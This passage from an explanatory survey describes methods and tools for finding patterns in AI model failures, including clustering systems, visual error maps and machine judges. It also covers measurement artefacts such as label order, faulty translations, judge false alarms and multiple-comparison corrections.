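So the program is good at recognising the same complaint in different words. Real outputs are harder because explanations from the first step can be faulty and ideas of what counts as one issue can differ. Two people might not agree very closely either. Still, a score of 0.14 is too low to rely on the counts without reading some of the outputs behind them. Standard clustering methods did worse, scoring between 0.01 and 0.05.

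*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, in which a language model diagnosing a wrong answer also uses correct answers that other models gave to the same question. It lists what a good answer requires, checks the wrong answer against the list, and labels the first major error. A model then sorts the labels into categories in batches, revising the categories as it goes, and can divide each category further. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of 17 categories it produced from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common category was faulty logic, followed by leaving out something the question had asked for.

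The results show why the kind of failure can matter more than the topic. On three difficult benchmarks intended mainly to test knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of errors were slips that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out a required element. A developer who knew only which benchmark a model had failed might work on the wrong ability.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues relied mostly on another language model to check the categories. Given each error with its assigned category and a random alternative, the model chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because hardly anyone would confuse a unit conversion error with a needless refusal. They also compared their results with an earlier manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on one benchmark and found similar proportions in each category. That is encouraging, but two analyses can find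 similar proportions and still categorize many of the individual answers differently.

### Comparing failures with successes

A list of failures shows what they share, but not whether the successes share it too. Suppose the library's assistant gives the wrong closing time for Easter Monday, Christmas Eve and the August bank holiday. Someone who sees only these answers might conclude that it gets closing times wrong. If they also see that it gives the right time for an ordinary Monday, they can reach the more useful conclusion that it gives the normal closing time on holidays.

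ProbeLLM makes this comparison within each group of failures. It picks a few typical failures from the middle of the group to show what the error is. To show where the error stops, it also picks some failures from the edge and pairs each with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. It then gives the whole set to a language model, which describes the error.

The program also writes its own questions, on new topics or as variations on earlier ones, so that it has enough cases to compare. As with the hate-speech game, the number of failures found this way doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. People who checked the process judged 94% of the reference answers correct, so a few of the recorded failures may have been right answers. They agreed with the machine judge on every verdict in their sample, and a test of whether the groups were coherent and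 distinct gave 93% accuracy.

ProbeAgent compares failures with other failures. A language model must judge that each description covers every failure in its group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. ProbeAgent produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of models and software. One describes an agent that "stays in research until the run ends" without creating the required file. This comparison is good for telling errors apart, but it can't show when the agent would have succeeded.

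Two people then judged 30 failures, each with its assigned description and a similar one from another group. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the others. The sample is small, but rejecting a similar description is much harder than rejecting a random one.

A language model can find some difference between almost any two sets of cases, especially if the sets are small. Three failures and three successes may differ in length, in politeness or in the day of the week they mention. To check whether a difference is related to failure, researchers can find new cases that fit the model's description and count how many fail, as Johnson and colleagues did for images.

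### Where the judgements came from

| System | What decided that an output was faulty | How human labels served as a check |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | A machine judge | They didn't; 12 practitioners rated the tool |
| LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge | An automatic score | The researchers' own notes on 297 outputs |
| ErrorMap | The benchmark's scoring | Proportions from an earlier manual analysis |
| ProbeLLM | A machine judge with a reference answer | Reviews of questions, verdicts, groups and descriptions |
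| ProbeAgent | A checker for each task | Two people's verdicts on 60 pairings of a failure and a description |

In their main tests, none of these five systems started from human judgements, and people only checked samples afterwards. Deblinder, the visual tool for grouping failure reports, started from people's own words but left the search for patterns to developers. CLEAR could combine the two approaches because it can skip its judge and take critiques from elsewhere, such as the librarians' notes. This would remove the judge's errors but not the grouping errors.

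### What tends to go wrong

Many groups are too broad to act on. For the technical support questions, one version of CLEAR put 68% of an older model's answers under "Lack of detail and clarity in answers", which tells a reader little more than a low score would. Broad groups can also form when a program follows a chain of similar failures. If A resembles B, B resembles C, and C resembles D, the program will group A with D even if they have nothing in common. ProbeAgent therefore also requires a group's members to be more similar to one another, on average, than any of them is to any failure outside the group. When Huang, Ma and colleagues removed this rule, 505 groups merged into 23, one of which contained 650 of the 961 failures.

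A stricter rule, though, can separate failures too finely to reveal patterns. At a much stricter setting, only 38 of 665 groups contained more than one failure. The others were single failures with a description attached.

Duplicate categories are harder to notice because each looks reasonable by itself. In CLEAR's general report on the technical support answers, 36.3% had "Omission of necessary details or steps" and 31.2% had "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses". Only 48.1% of the answers had any issue, so at least 19.4% must have had both, which is more than half of each group. A developer who treats these as separate problems might plan two fixes when one would be enough.

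Chirkova and colleagues found in early trials that language models also invent issues in fully correct outputs, and that GPT-4o tended to list three issues for any output when allowed to name more than one. Their program therefore analyzes only low-scoring outputs and prompts the model for one issue. The same problem is a reason to be cautious about CLEAR's figures, because its judge evaluates both right and wrong answers, often without an answer key.

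An explanation may be wrong even when the error it describes is real. ProbeAgent tests some of its explanations by building new tasks that keep the supposed trigger and change the rest. Of 119 explanations tested this way, 48 described an error that never recurred, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks. Another 25 had too few tests to judge. If an error doesn't recur, it may have been peculiar to the original task, or the explanation may have been wrong.

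These methods can miss rare errors at several points. CLEAR builds its list of issues from at most 150 critiques. If these are a random sample, a fault that appears in 1% of critiques has a 22% chance of being absent, and one or two mentions may not be enough to put it on a list of at most 15 issues. ErrorAtlas started from about a tenth of the failures and left out rare categories. ProbeLLM's clustering method sets aside cases that have no close neighbours, which amounted to between 32% and 51% of cases for the five models with published figures. Some of these are one-off errors, but others may be the first examples of a pattern, so they are a good place for a person to start reading.

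## How are error patterns displayed, and do the displays help?

A program can sort thousands of faulty outputs into groups, but a person still has to decide which groups reflect a real weakness. To decide, people need to move easily between a group and its cases and test their guesses on new cases. Deblinder, which Cabrera and colleagues built in 2021, was an early attempt to support this work using ordinary people's descriptions of errors.

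### Collecting failure reports

The task determines whether a failure report should describe how an output is wrong or why. Cabrera and colleagues recommend asking how when the task is open-ended. For example, if a caption says a dog has a tennis ball but the picture shows a frisbee, a user can describe the mistake. When a classifier answers only "glasses" or "no glasses", how the answer is wrong is obvious, so they asked why it was wrong.

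A "why" report is a guess about the cause of an error, because people can see the picture but not what happened inside the model. If the clear-framed glasses that a classifier missed were all worn low on the face, people might attribute the errors to the clear frames when the real cause was their position.

Cabrera and colleagues collected 163 "why" reports on the glasses classifier and 55 "how" reports on a captioning model. They paid each crowd worker $1 to explain three known failures, so the glasses reports cost about $54 before any fees. Users of a finished product would have to notice failures themselves and would probably report few of the subtle ones.

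*WeAudit* (2025) describes a more structured form for reporting harmful output from image generators. In early trials, users often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to explain it. One user noticed that the generated images of "poor people" all had the same style of dress, but couldn't say why this was a problem. The form therefore asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like with the problem fixed. The last answer often clarifies what bothered the user, even if developers never make the suggested fix.

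WeAudit also shows users the number of reports for each type of harm and each affected group, and highlights those with few reports. This should broaden the search, but it means the counts partly reflect what the tool highlighted. Other users then check whether each report is clear and whether they understand the harm. In interviews with the designers, developers warned against discarding reports that nobody else recognises, because a lone report may come from someone in an affected minority.

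### The map and the hypothesis panel

Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and uses their embeddings to place them on a map. Phrases that appear in more reports are larger and darker. Hovering over a phrase shows a few images and excerpts, and clicking on it lists every report that contains it. On the captioning map, "frisbee" and "running" were prominent because the model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee and many upright animals as running.

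A developer who suspects a pattern names it in a side panel and adds the reports that fit. The developer can then test the pattern in two ways. One is to search the photo site Flickr for, say, people wearing glasses with clear frames, run the classifier on the photos and mark each answer right or wrong. The other is to take a photo the classifier got wrong, darken the frames in an image editor and see whether the answer changes. For either test, a bar shows the results so far.

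The search can find successes that failure reports leave out. But Flickr photos differ from the celebrity portraits used to train the classifier, so the classifier might do badly on them regardless of the glasses. A fair test would also include Flickr photos of people in thick frames. Editing a photo avoids this problem if the edit changes only the frames.

### Ten practitioners and the glasses classifier

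Cabrera and colleagues asked ten people with at least three years of machine learning experience to form and test two or three hypotheses each, in sessions of up to an hour.

| Suspected weakness | Participants who named it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or no rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Something covering the eyes | 4 |
| Poor-quality photo | 2 |
| Face turned to one side | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
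| Eyes in shadow | 1 |
| Glasses worn in an unusual position | 1 |

Eight of the ten got their ideas from the map, and the other two started from their own hunches. The overlap suggests that the tool brings out the most common themes in a set of reports. But all ten looked at the same 163 reports, so their agreement is weak evidence about the classifier. The study also had no comparison group reading the reports as a plain list, so it can't show how much the map helped.

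One participant didn't realise at first that the reports covered only misclassified images. Someone who makes that mistake could easily think a large word on the map means a high error rate.

Cabrera and colleagues then tested whether the suspected weaknesses could help improve the classifier. They retrained it on random portions of its original training images, plus one of three additions.

| Added images | Source | Number |
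|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Original collection | 600 |
| Untargeted | Web search | 644 |
| Targeted at suspected weaknesses | Web search | 673 |

The classifier did best with the targeted images at almost every training set size. The untargeted web images also consistently beat more images from the original source, so part of the benefit came from using a new source. The gains shrank as the training set grew, which isn't surprising, since 673 images are less than 2% of a training set of 40,000.

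This is better evidence about covered faces than about thin frames. Of the targeted images, 527 showed people with covered faces, 312 of them without glasses, and only 145 showed clear glasses. The researchers also measured performance on the test set as a whole, so the classifier may have improved without getting better at the thin frames that seven participants had singled out.

### Tables of errors by model

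Developers can compare several models in a table with a row for each error category and a column for each model, but only if the categories are the same for every model. When Yehudai and colleagues used CLEAR on two models' answers to technical support questions, it produced a separate list of issues for each model. One list included "Omission of relevant links or references", which affected 9.2% of that model's answers, and the other did not. The second model may never have made this mistake, or CLEAR may have put it under a broader heading. CLEAR can also use a fixed list of issues, which would make the two models easier to compare.

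Readers also need to know what the percentages are out of. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools to act on images, gives each category as a share of the model's own failures. In a small model with 4 billion parameters, 51% of failures were task failures, where the agent didn't complete the job. In Anthropic's much larger Opus, task failures made up 23%, while factual errors, where the agent completed the job but misread the image, made up 53%. These shares don't show whether larger models misread more images, because they leave out how often each model failed overall.

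| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100 tasks | 80 | 30 |
| Didn't complete the task | 48 (60%) | 9 (30%) |
| Completed it but misread the image | 20 (25%) | 15 (50%) |
| Other | 12 (15%) | 6 (20%) |

The share of misread images doubles even though their number falls. The definitions add to this effect, because an error counts as factual only if the agent completes the task. If a small model misreads the image and then gets stuck, that counts as a task failure instead.

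### Decision trees

A decision tree divides cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, and can show which combinations of conditions go with failure. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, used such trees in Pandora, the forerunner of Deblinder mentioned earlier. They had crowd workers judge whether captions for 1,000 images would do as descriptions for a visually impaired person. Pandora grouped the images by content and built a tree for each group. At the end of each branch, developers could see how many captions were satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and open the images.

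| Images | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Vegetables | 100% |
| Baseball | 80% |
| Kitchens | 58.6% |
| People with phones, ties or hats | 45.5% |
| All images | 57.8% |

The captioner that Nushi and colleagues studied did poorly overall, but slightly better on kitchens than on images in general. Their display makes kitchens look like a weak spot because it uses red for every group that scored 65% or lower.

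The tree for kitchens was more useful, because it showed that captions usually failed when someone in the picture was standing. The researchers looked at the images and found that people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. A developer who had seen only the tree might have looked for a problem with recognising standing people.

The tree for baseball used the words the system detected in each image rather than what people saw there. Captions were usually wrong when the system detected a kite in a baseball scene. Across the whole collection, it detected a cat in 20% of images, though only 3.8% contained one. These false detections are a useful warning sign because the system can check for them without human help.

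Decision trees based on what people saw in the images predicted whether a caption would satisfy people with 75.6% accuracy when each group of images had its own tree. A single tree for all the images was 59.7% accurate, barely better than always guessing "satisfactory" (57.8%). But 1,000 images in 30 groups is only about 33 per group, and fewer per branch, so a striking branch may be based on a handful of captions. Trees also tend to leave out a condition that overlaps with one already used, so a condition missing from the tree may still matter.

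### Comparing two models side by side

Developers who have changed a model mainly want to know how it differs from the old one. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Google built for this. Each row of its table shows a prompt, two models' answers, a machine judge's average score and a summary of the judge's reasons. Charts beside the table show which kinds of prompt each model does better on, which reasons the judge gives most often, and which phrases one model uses far more than the other. Selecting an item in a chart narrows the table to the matching cases.

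More than 400 people used the tool in its first three months, and the researchers watched six Google employees use it. One noticed that their new model had answered a coding prompt with only code, while the old one had also explained the code. That employee filtered for coding prompts, found more examples, and saw that the judge credited the old model with clear explanations much more often. Another started from a category where one model had an unusually high win rate and found some very short, faulty answers. Both employees needed a chart and a table to get far.

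The counts of reasons, however, leave out the reasons behind minority ratings. If four of six ratings favour one answer, the tool summarises only the reasons behind those four, so the chart makes the judge look more consistent than it is. One of the six employees had a good way to check the judge, which was to hide its scores and try to predict them.

### Counts and base rates

A display that includes only failures makes popular topics look worse than they are. Suppose users of the library's assistant file 40 failure reports about opening hours and 10 about large-print books. On a map like Deblinder's, "opening hours" would be the larger phrase. But if users had asked 2,000 questions about opening hours and 50 about large print, they would have reported failures for 2% of the opening-hours questions and 20% of the large-print questions.

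A chart in *Gym-Anything* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary software, shows how often each of 15 behaviours occurred in failed and in successful runs. The language model that described the runs was not given their outcomes. The agent abandoned the program's main interface for another tool, such as the command line, in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

This comparison shows that switching is associated with failure, but not how often runs with a switch fail, because that also depends on the overall failure rate. Two thirds of runs with a switch would be failures if half of all runs failed, but only 18% if a tenth did. The agents may also have switched because their runs were already going badly, in which case stopping them from switching wouldn't help.

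Some problems are visible only across a set of outputs. If an image generator draws 20 nurses and they are all women, none of the pictures is wrong by itself. *Vipera* (2025) tested a tool that uses visual displays and suggestions from a language model to help people check image generators. Many users began to comment on whole sets of images, with remarks such as "The characters are highly homogeneous."

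### What the user tests measured

The 12 practitioners who tried CLEAR gave it 4.33 out of 5 for its potential to reveal issues they would have overlooked, but some found its descriptions vague or couldn't tell which errors were most serious, and users asked for severity labels. *Divisi* (2025) had 13 data scientists think aloud while using an interactive tool to search for unusual subgroups in data. They particularly valued finding that an unexpected variable mattered. Both results show that people like the tools, but people can like a tool even when it misleads them.

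In *Evalet*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured what people found using a tool that maps fragments of AI outputs. A machine judge picks out the fragments, describes what each one does, and rates it. The map places fragments with similar functions together. For example, one explanation of immune cells for a small child might mention "microscopic guns" and another might compare the cells to tanks. Both would appear under war imagery, and a large cluster there would be a sign that the model relies on such imagery too much.

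Ten people with experience of language models spent 15 minutes with this version and 15 minutes with one that judged whole outputs.

| Average per person | Fragments | Whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the judge's verdicts | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found in the model's outputs | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the model's problems (out of 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |

The difference in the middle row was not statistically significant. The fragments helped people find problems with the judge but not with the model, although people felt better able to act on the problems they found. Some participants said they lost track of broader features, such as an output's structure, and one complained of too many colours. Both versions had a map, so the study doesn't show whether a map is better than a list. Kim and colleagues counted the problems people listed but did not check them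 against an independent answer.

Tests of viewers for agent runs have measured how well people look up facts in one run, which is useful but simpler than recognising a pattern across hundreds. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people correctly answered 21 of 25 questions using a visual display of coding agents' runs. They had all used a command-line viewer first, and the questions suited a visual search, as the paper acknowledges. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people found key information in a run using two interfaces, and varied the order of the interfaces to avoid order effects.

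### Flattened maps distort distances

Maps like Deblinder's and Evalet's have to reduce hundreds of numbers for each item to two coordinates, which always distorts some distances. If four complaints are all equally unlike one another, a flat map can't show them that way, because at most three points on it can all be the same distance apart. Placing the complaints at the corners of a square, for example, makes the diagonal pairs look 41% further apart than the others.

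The distortion can be much worse than this. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, studied t-SNE, a popular method for making such maps. For each item $i$, t-SNE calculates how strongly every other item $j$ counts as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two items in the full embedding, and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. This factor cancels, so the map stays the same.

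Suppose squared distances are 1 between comments in the same group and 4 between comments in different groups. Comments in different groups are then twice as far apart as comments in the same group, so the groups are clearly distinct. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%, and the groups barely exist. t-SNE can draw exactly the same neat clusters in both cases. Distances like the second set could arise if each comment were mostly about its own problem and shared only a faint theme with others.

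Bergam and colleagues also found that outliers often appeared inside a cluster, which could hide a rare failure among common ones. In another experiment, adding a single point at the average of the data made two real clusters disappear from the display. Deblinder and Evalet use a different method, UMAP, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. However, Bergam and colleagues cite evidence of similar distortions in UMAP, and a proof that any method of this kind must misrepresent which items are near each other in almost all datasets.

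Drawing the map several times shows whether its clusters are stable, but stable clusters aren't necessarily real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that on some datasets the clusters change from run to run, and proposes showing many maps together to make this visible. On other datasets, the maps were extremely stable while fitting noise. It is safer to measure distances in the full embedding and to read the comments.

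User preferences aren't a good guide to which map to trust either. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of these methods, people prefer maps that "catch the eye", which depends partly on how clearly the classes separate. A designer who picks the map users like best may therefore pick one that exaggerates the clusters.

### Convincing groups and false hypotheses

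People can draw the wrong conclusion from a group even when the group is real. The object detection study by Johnson and colleagues, described earlier, shows how often this happens. Its participants, computer science students who knew some machine learning, saw 20 images from each group, with the detector's misses outlined in red.

A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that type of object. The researchers found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of these were correct.

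| What participants saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino had a statistically significant advantage over random errors. Yet participants found the groups from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and about equally easy. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct only 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' groups.

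Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs look for errors. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 giraffes standing behind trees. A program might group the ten that the detector missed, and anyone who saw only those images would conclude that trees are the problem. That description would fit every image in the group, but it would be wrong because the detector finds most giraffes behind trees.

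Asking several people is a partial safeguard. Three participants saw each group. For one group, all three wrote that the detector missed broccoli on pizza, but they all gave the same description for only 25% of the programs' groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Disagreements at least provide more than one hypothesis to test.

Several participants wanted to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to test a description on other images from the dataset. For such requests, most existing tools find images similar to the ones that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools look for counterexamples instead. In the invented case, these would be the 90 giraffes behind trees that the detector found.

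## How can a real pattern be told from an artefact of measurement?

The trees seemed to explain the missed giraffes only because the display left out the giraffes the detector had found. A pattern like this is an artefact, meaning that it comes from how people selected, labelled or counted the errors and would change or disappear if they had done so differently. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) describes several artefacts from a single project, starting with the project's first result.

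Beesetty gave mathematics word problems to twelve models in a total of eleven languages and analysed 2,316 graded answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, checked each answer for three kinds of failure and quoted evidence for any it found. Beesetty was most interested in "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve models, which looks like a solid finding.

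### One failure, two labels

Another category was "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are right and a later mistake makes the rest wrong. Many failures fit both descriptions. Suppose pens cost £2 each for the first ten and £1 each after that. A model mentions the discount, correctly works out that ten pens cost £20, and then prices the remaining pens at £2 each too. This fits Collapse because the model mentioned the discount but didn't apply it, and it also fits Drift because the error came after correct early steps.

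The judge quoted evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of failures, and those categories were nearly always Collapse and Drift. Beesetty's program gave each failure only one label, because it tested for the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. When Beesetty tested for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. These ranges come from the six orders that can give different results.

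| Category | Lowest share of failures | Highest share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | 26.4% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning Drift | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Broken output format | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| None of these | 8.5% | 8.5% |

About 26% of failures showed only Collapse, 15% showed only Drift, and half showed both. When each failure was given only the first label that fit, all the failures that showed both were counted under whichever category was tested first. Counting every label that fits is better because the results don't depend on the order of the tests. By that count, the judge found Collapse in 76% of failures and Drift in 65%, which add up to more than 100% because of the overlap.

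The overlap ranged from 11% of failures for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72% for the least accurate model, so single labels are least informative about the weakest models. Sonnet 5's low figure may be unreliable because it was judging its own answers.

### Do people see the same category?

Native speakers of all eleven languages checked 179 of the answers. For each answer they thought was wrong, they also said whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They agreed with the judge on that question 50.7% of the time, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

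| Who is compared, and on what | Answers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First native speakers and the judge, on whether the answer is correct | 178 | 0.932 |
| First native speakers and the judge, on Collapse | 142 | 0.093 |
| First and second native speakers, on Collapse | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second native speakers and the judge, on Collapse | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second native speakers and the judge with the human instructions, on Collapse | 106 | 0.636 |

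The results for Collapse in the first two rows reflect a problem with the judge rather than a category too vague to measure. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same answers, and the two sets of people agreed fairly well.

The judge had different instructions from the people. Its definition included details that the model had "invented" as well as noticed. It had to search every answer for every kind of failure, which makes finding some more likely, and grade against the reference answer. Unlike the people, it had no worked example. When Beesetty gave the judge model the people's instructions word for word, it agreed with the second native speakers almost as well as the first native speakers did. Nobody knows which difference mattered most.

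The two sets of people may have agreed partly because they read the same example, which could have given them the same narrow idea of the category. The kappa of 0.659 also leaves out 21 answers that the second speakers found unclear. If all 21 count as Collapse, kappa falls to 0.467, which is still far above the judge's original figures.

### Faults in the test itself

In the sample, the judge marked Collapse in 66.2% of the wrong answers, 1.81 times the 36.6% marked by the first native speakers. Beesetty split the disagreements by language and then by problem, and found that much of the excess came from two problems about spotted puppies. The overall ratio alone would suggest that the judge was badly biased.

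In the English version, Ibrahim has dogs with "13 puppies with spots" each, but the Bengali and Chinese translations don't say that these puppies have spots. This changes the number of spotted puppies from 801 of 900 (89%) to 99 (11%). Most models correctly solved the problem they were given, answered 11%, and were marked wrong. No model was marked correct on either problem in Bengali or Chinese. The judge attributed 27 of the 32 sampled answers to Collapse, while the two sets of native speakers did so for 4 and 8. One reviewer remarked unprompted that the question never mentioned Ibrahim's puppies having spots.

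Outside these two problems, the judge marked Collapse only 1.17 times as often as people did. The faulty translations don't fully explain the gap, because the judge also marked Collapse far more often than people did in the intact translations of the same problems (76% against 28%). But most of those answers were in Telugu, and Beesetty was the first Telugu reviewer.

Faults like these can also create false patterns in a model's accuracy. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested models on a standard set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, and the other models also did worse in French. Part of the cause was that the program that extracted the answers treated every point as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Allowing for French number formats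 raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. After similar corrections to the English questions, the gap between the two languages was 1.2 points, or three questions.

Peter and colleagues took questions that strong models had failed and retranslated them until models could solve them. This method favoured a small gap, but the faults they found were real. Comparing models would not have revealed these faults, since a faulty question tends to make every model fail in the same way.

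### Four checks on failure categories

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares how often different models fail in a particular way:

1. Change the order in which the program tests for categories. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. In an early sample from six languages, the judge and the native speakers found Collapse about equally often (62.1% and 58.6%), because the first reviews to arrive were for languages in which the models did best.
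4. If the judge finds a fault much more often than people do, look at the items responsible before calling it bias.

The first two checks take almost no extra work because they reuse existing labels, but the evidence for them is narrow. The 2,316 answers come from 22 school mathematics problems with only eight different structures, and the study tested one home-made category and one judge. Each round had only one reviewer per language, so a strict reviewer can't be distinguished from a language in which models make more errors. Disagreement over individual answers also doesn't prove that the totals are wrong, and the human sample was too small to test whether the models' rankings would change. The study is good evidence that artefacts can be large, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere.

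### False alarms from machine judges

Some apparent error patterns include outputs that aren't wrong. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read car warranty claims and recommend repairs. A machine judge compared 1,500 recommendations with the repairs on record and gave 81 of them low scores. The researchers then read all 81.

| What the researchers found | Cases | Share of all 81 | Share of the 46 clear errors |
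|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 19 | 23% | |
| Part named more broadly or narrowly | 16 | 20% | |
| Left out a repair | 17 | 21% | 37% |
| Right part, wrong repair | 6 | 7% | 13% |
| Wrong part | 23 | 28% | 50% |

In one of the 19 false alarms, the model recommended replacing a tyre, and the record differed only in adding how the damage had happened. Another 16 cases are debatable, since naming a whole sunroof instead of its track and shade could distort a cost estimate. Without these two groups, wrong parts account for half of the errors instead of just over a quarter, so the false alarms had hidden the main pattern. The researchers didn't read the other 1,419 recommendations for this analysis, so the analysis can't show how many errors the judge missed.

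A machine judge can produce many false alarms even if it usually agrees with people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It failed 37.9% of the answers, and people had accepted more than a quarter of those (10.8% of all answers). It sometimes failed answers that were correct but short on detail. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that machine judges also called AI-written code comments too generic or not detailed enough more readily than experts did. An apparent pattern of vague answers may therefore reflect a strict judge.

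Changing the judge can also change the error pattern for the same outputs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined judges of agents that operate phones. Judges built on GPT models mostly erred by failing successful runs, often because they relied too much on the final screenshot. Judges built on Qwen models mostly erred by passing failed runs, for example when the agent had done only part of the task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), on human rights, ChatGPT flagged too many answers as violations, while three other judges mostly missed violations.

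Average agreement can hide a category that judges can't apply at all. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people labelled outputs using a list of reasoning failures and agreed with a kappa of 0.906. Two machine judges agreed on 71.3% of outputs overall and on 90.3% of those without a failure. They agreed on none of the cases of "Confidence Snowballing", in which a small early error spreads unnoticed.

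Sometimes a judge flags a real error that the answer key doesn't cover. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a human review of 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the false claim the test was designed to induce. In 22 of them the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none was clearly a false alarm. When something never occurs in a sample of $n$ cases, its true rate is probably below $3/n$, so the rate of clear false alarms among such answers is probably below 12%.

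Machine labels can also be nearly as reliable as human ones. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's labels for types of reasoning failure with human labels on 100 examples and found a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.80 between people. But in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), automatic rules matched the final human label in only 154 of 300 failures. Each new judge or set of rules therefore needs to be checked against human labels, preferably category by category.

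### Do successful cases have the same faults?

A fault can be real, correctly labelled and common among failures, yet have little to do with why they failed. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents that debate a question over several rounds. They drew up a list of errors from 3,211 failed debates, then used a language model to check 500 successful debates for errors without giving it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

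| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning appears in a third of the failed debates, but it is just as common in debates that end well, so the way the agents handle disagreement and correction looks like a better place to start. A developer who read only the failed debates would not see this and might start with the faulty reasoning.

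The size of the gaps is less certain, because Pitre and colleagues labelled the failed debates with instructions that assumed a failure and the successful ones with instructions that didn't. They interpret only the large gaps for this reason. Such assumptions can matter a lot. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a single false note about the outcome overturned up to 40% of a machine judge's correct verdicts. The definition of one recovery error is also partly circular, because it refers to the correct final answer, which makes it harder for a successful debate to be labelled with that error. Labelling both groups with the same instructions, and with definitions that don't refer to the outcome, would give a fairer comparison.

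Pitre and colleagues took more care to avoid biasing their annotators. Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before they saw the list of errors. If they had seen the list first, they might have reported "premature consensus" only because it was listed. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched a specific category on the list and 98.1% matched a broad one. A high match rate is good evidence that the list covers what people notice, but weaker evidence that the categories are distinct, since a broad enough category will match almost anything.

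### Forty topics and a little luck

Chance can also produce convincing patterns if people check enough groups. Suppose the library's assistant gets 15% of its answers wrong on every topic, so that it has no weak topics at all. The librarians collect ten answers on each of 40 topics. Any one topic has a 5% chance of containing four or more wrong answers. If the topics are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

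$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

The librarians should expect about two such topics, each appearing to have an error rate of at least 40%. Even if they report only those two, the calculation has to include all 40 topics they checked. If the topics overlap, the tests are not independent and the 87% will change, but the danger remains.

Two common corrections account for testing many groups at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of groups, so each of the 40 topics must meet a limit of 0.125%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the groups from the least likely result to the most likely and gives the $k$th group a limit of $k \times 5\%/40$. It then keeps the group furthest down the ranking that meets its limit, along with every group above it. In this invented example, the other 35 topics have three or fewer wrong answers each.

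| Topic | Wrong out of 10 | Chance of this many or more | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-print books | 7 | 0.01% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Loans from other libraries | 6 | 0.14% | 0.125% | 0.25% |
| Room bookings | 5 | 0.99% | 0.125% | 0.375% |
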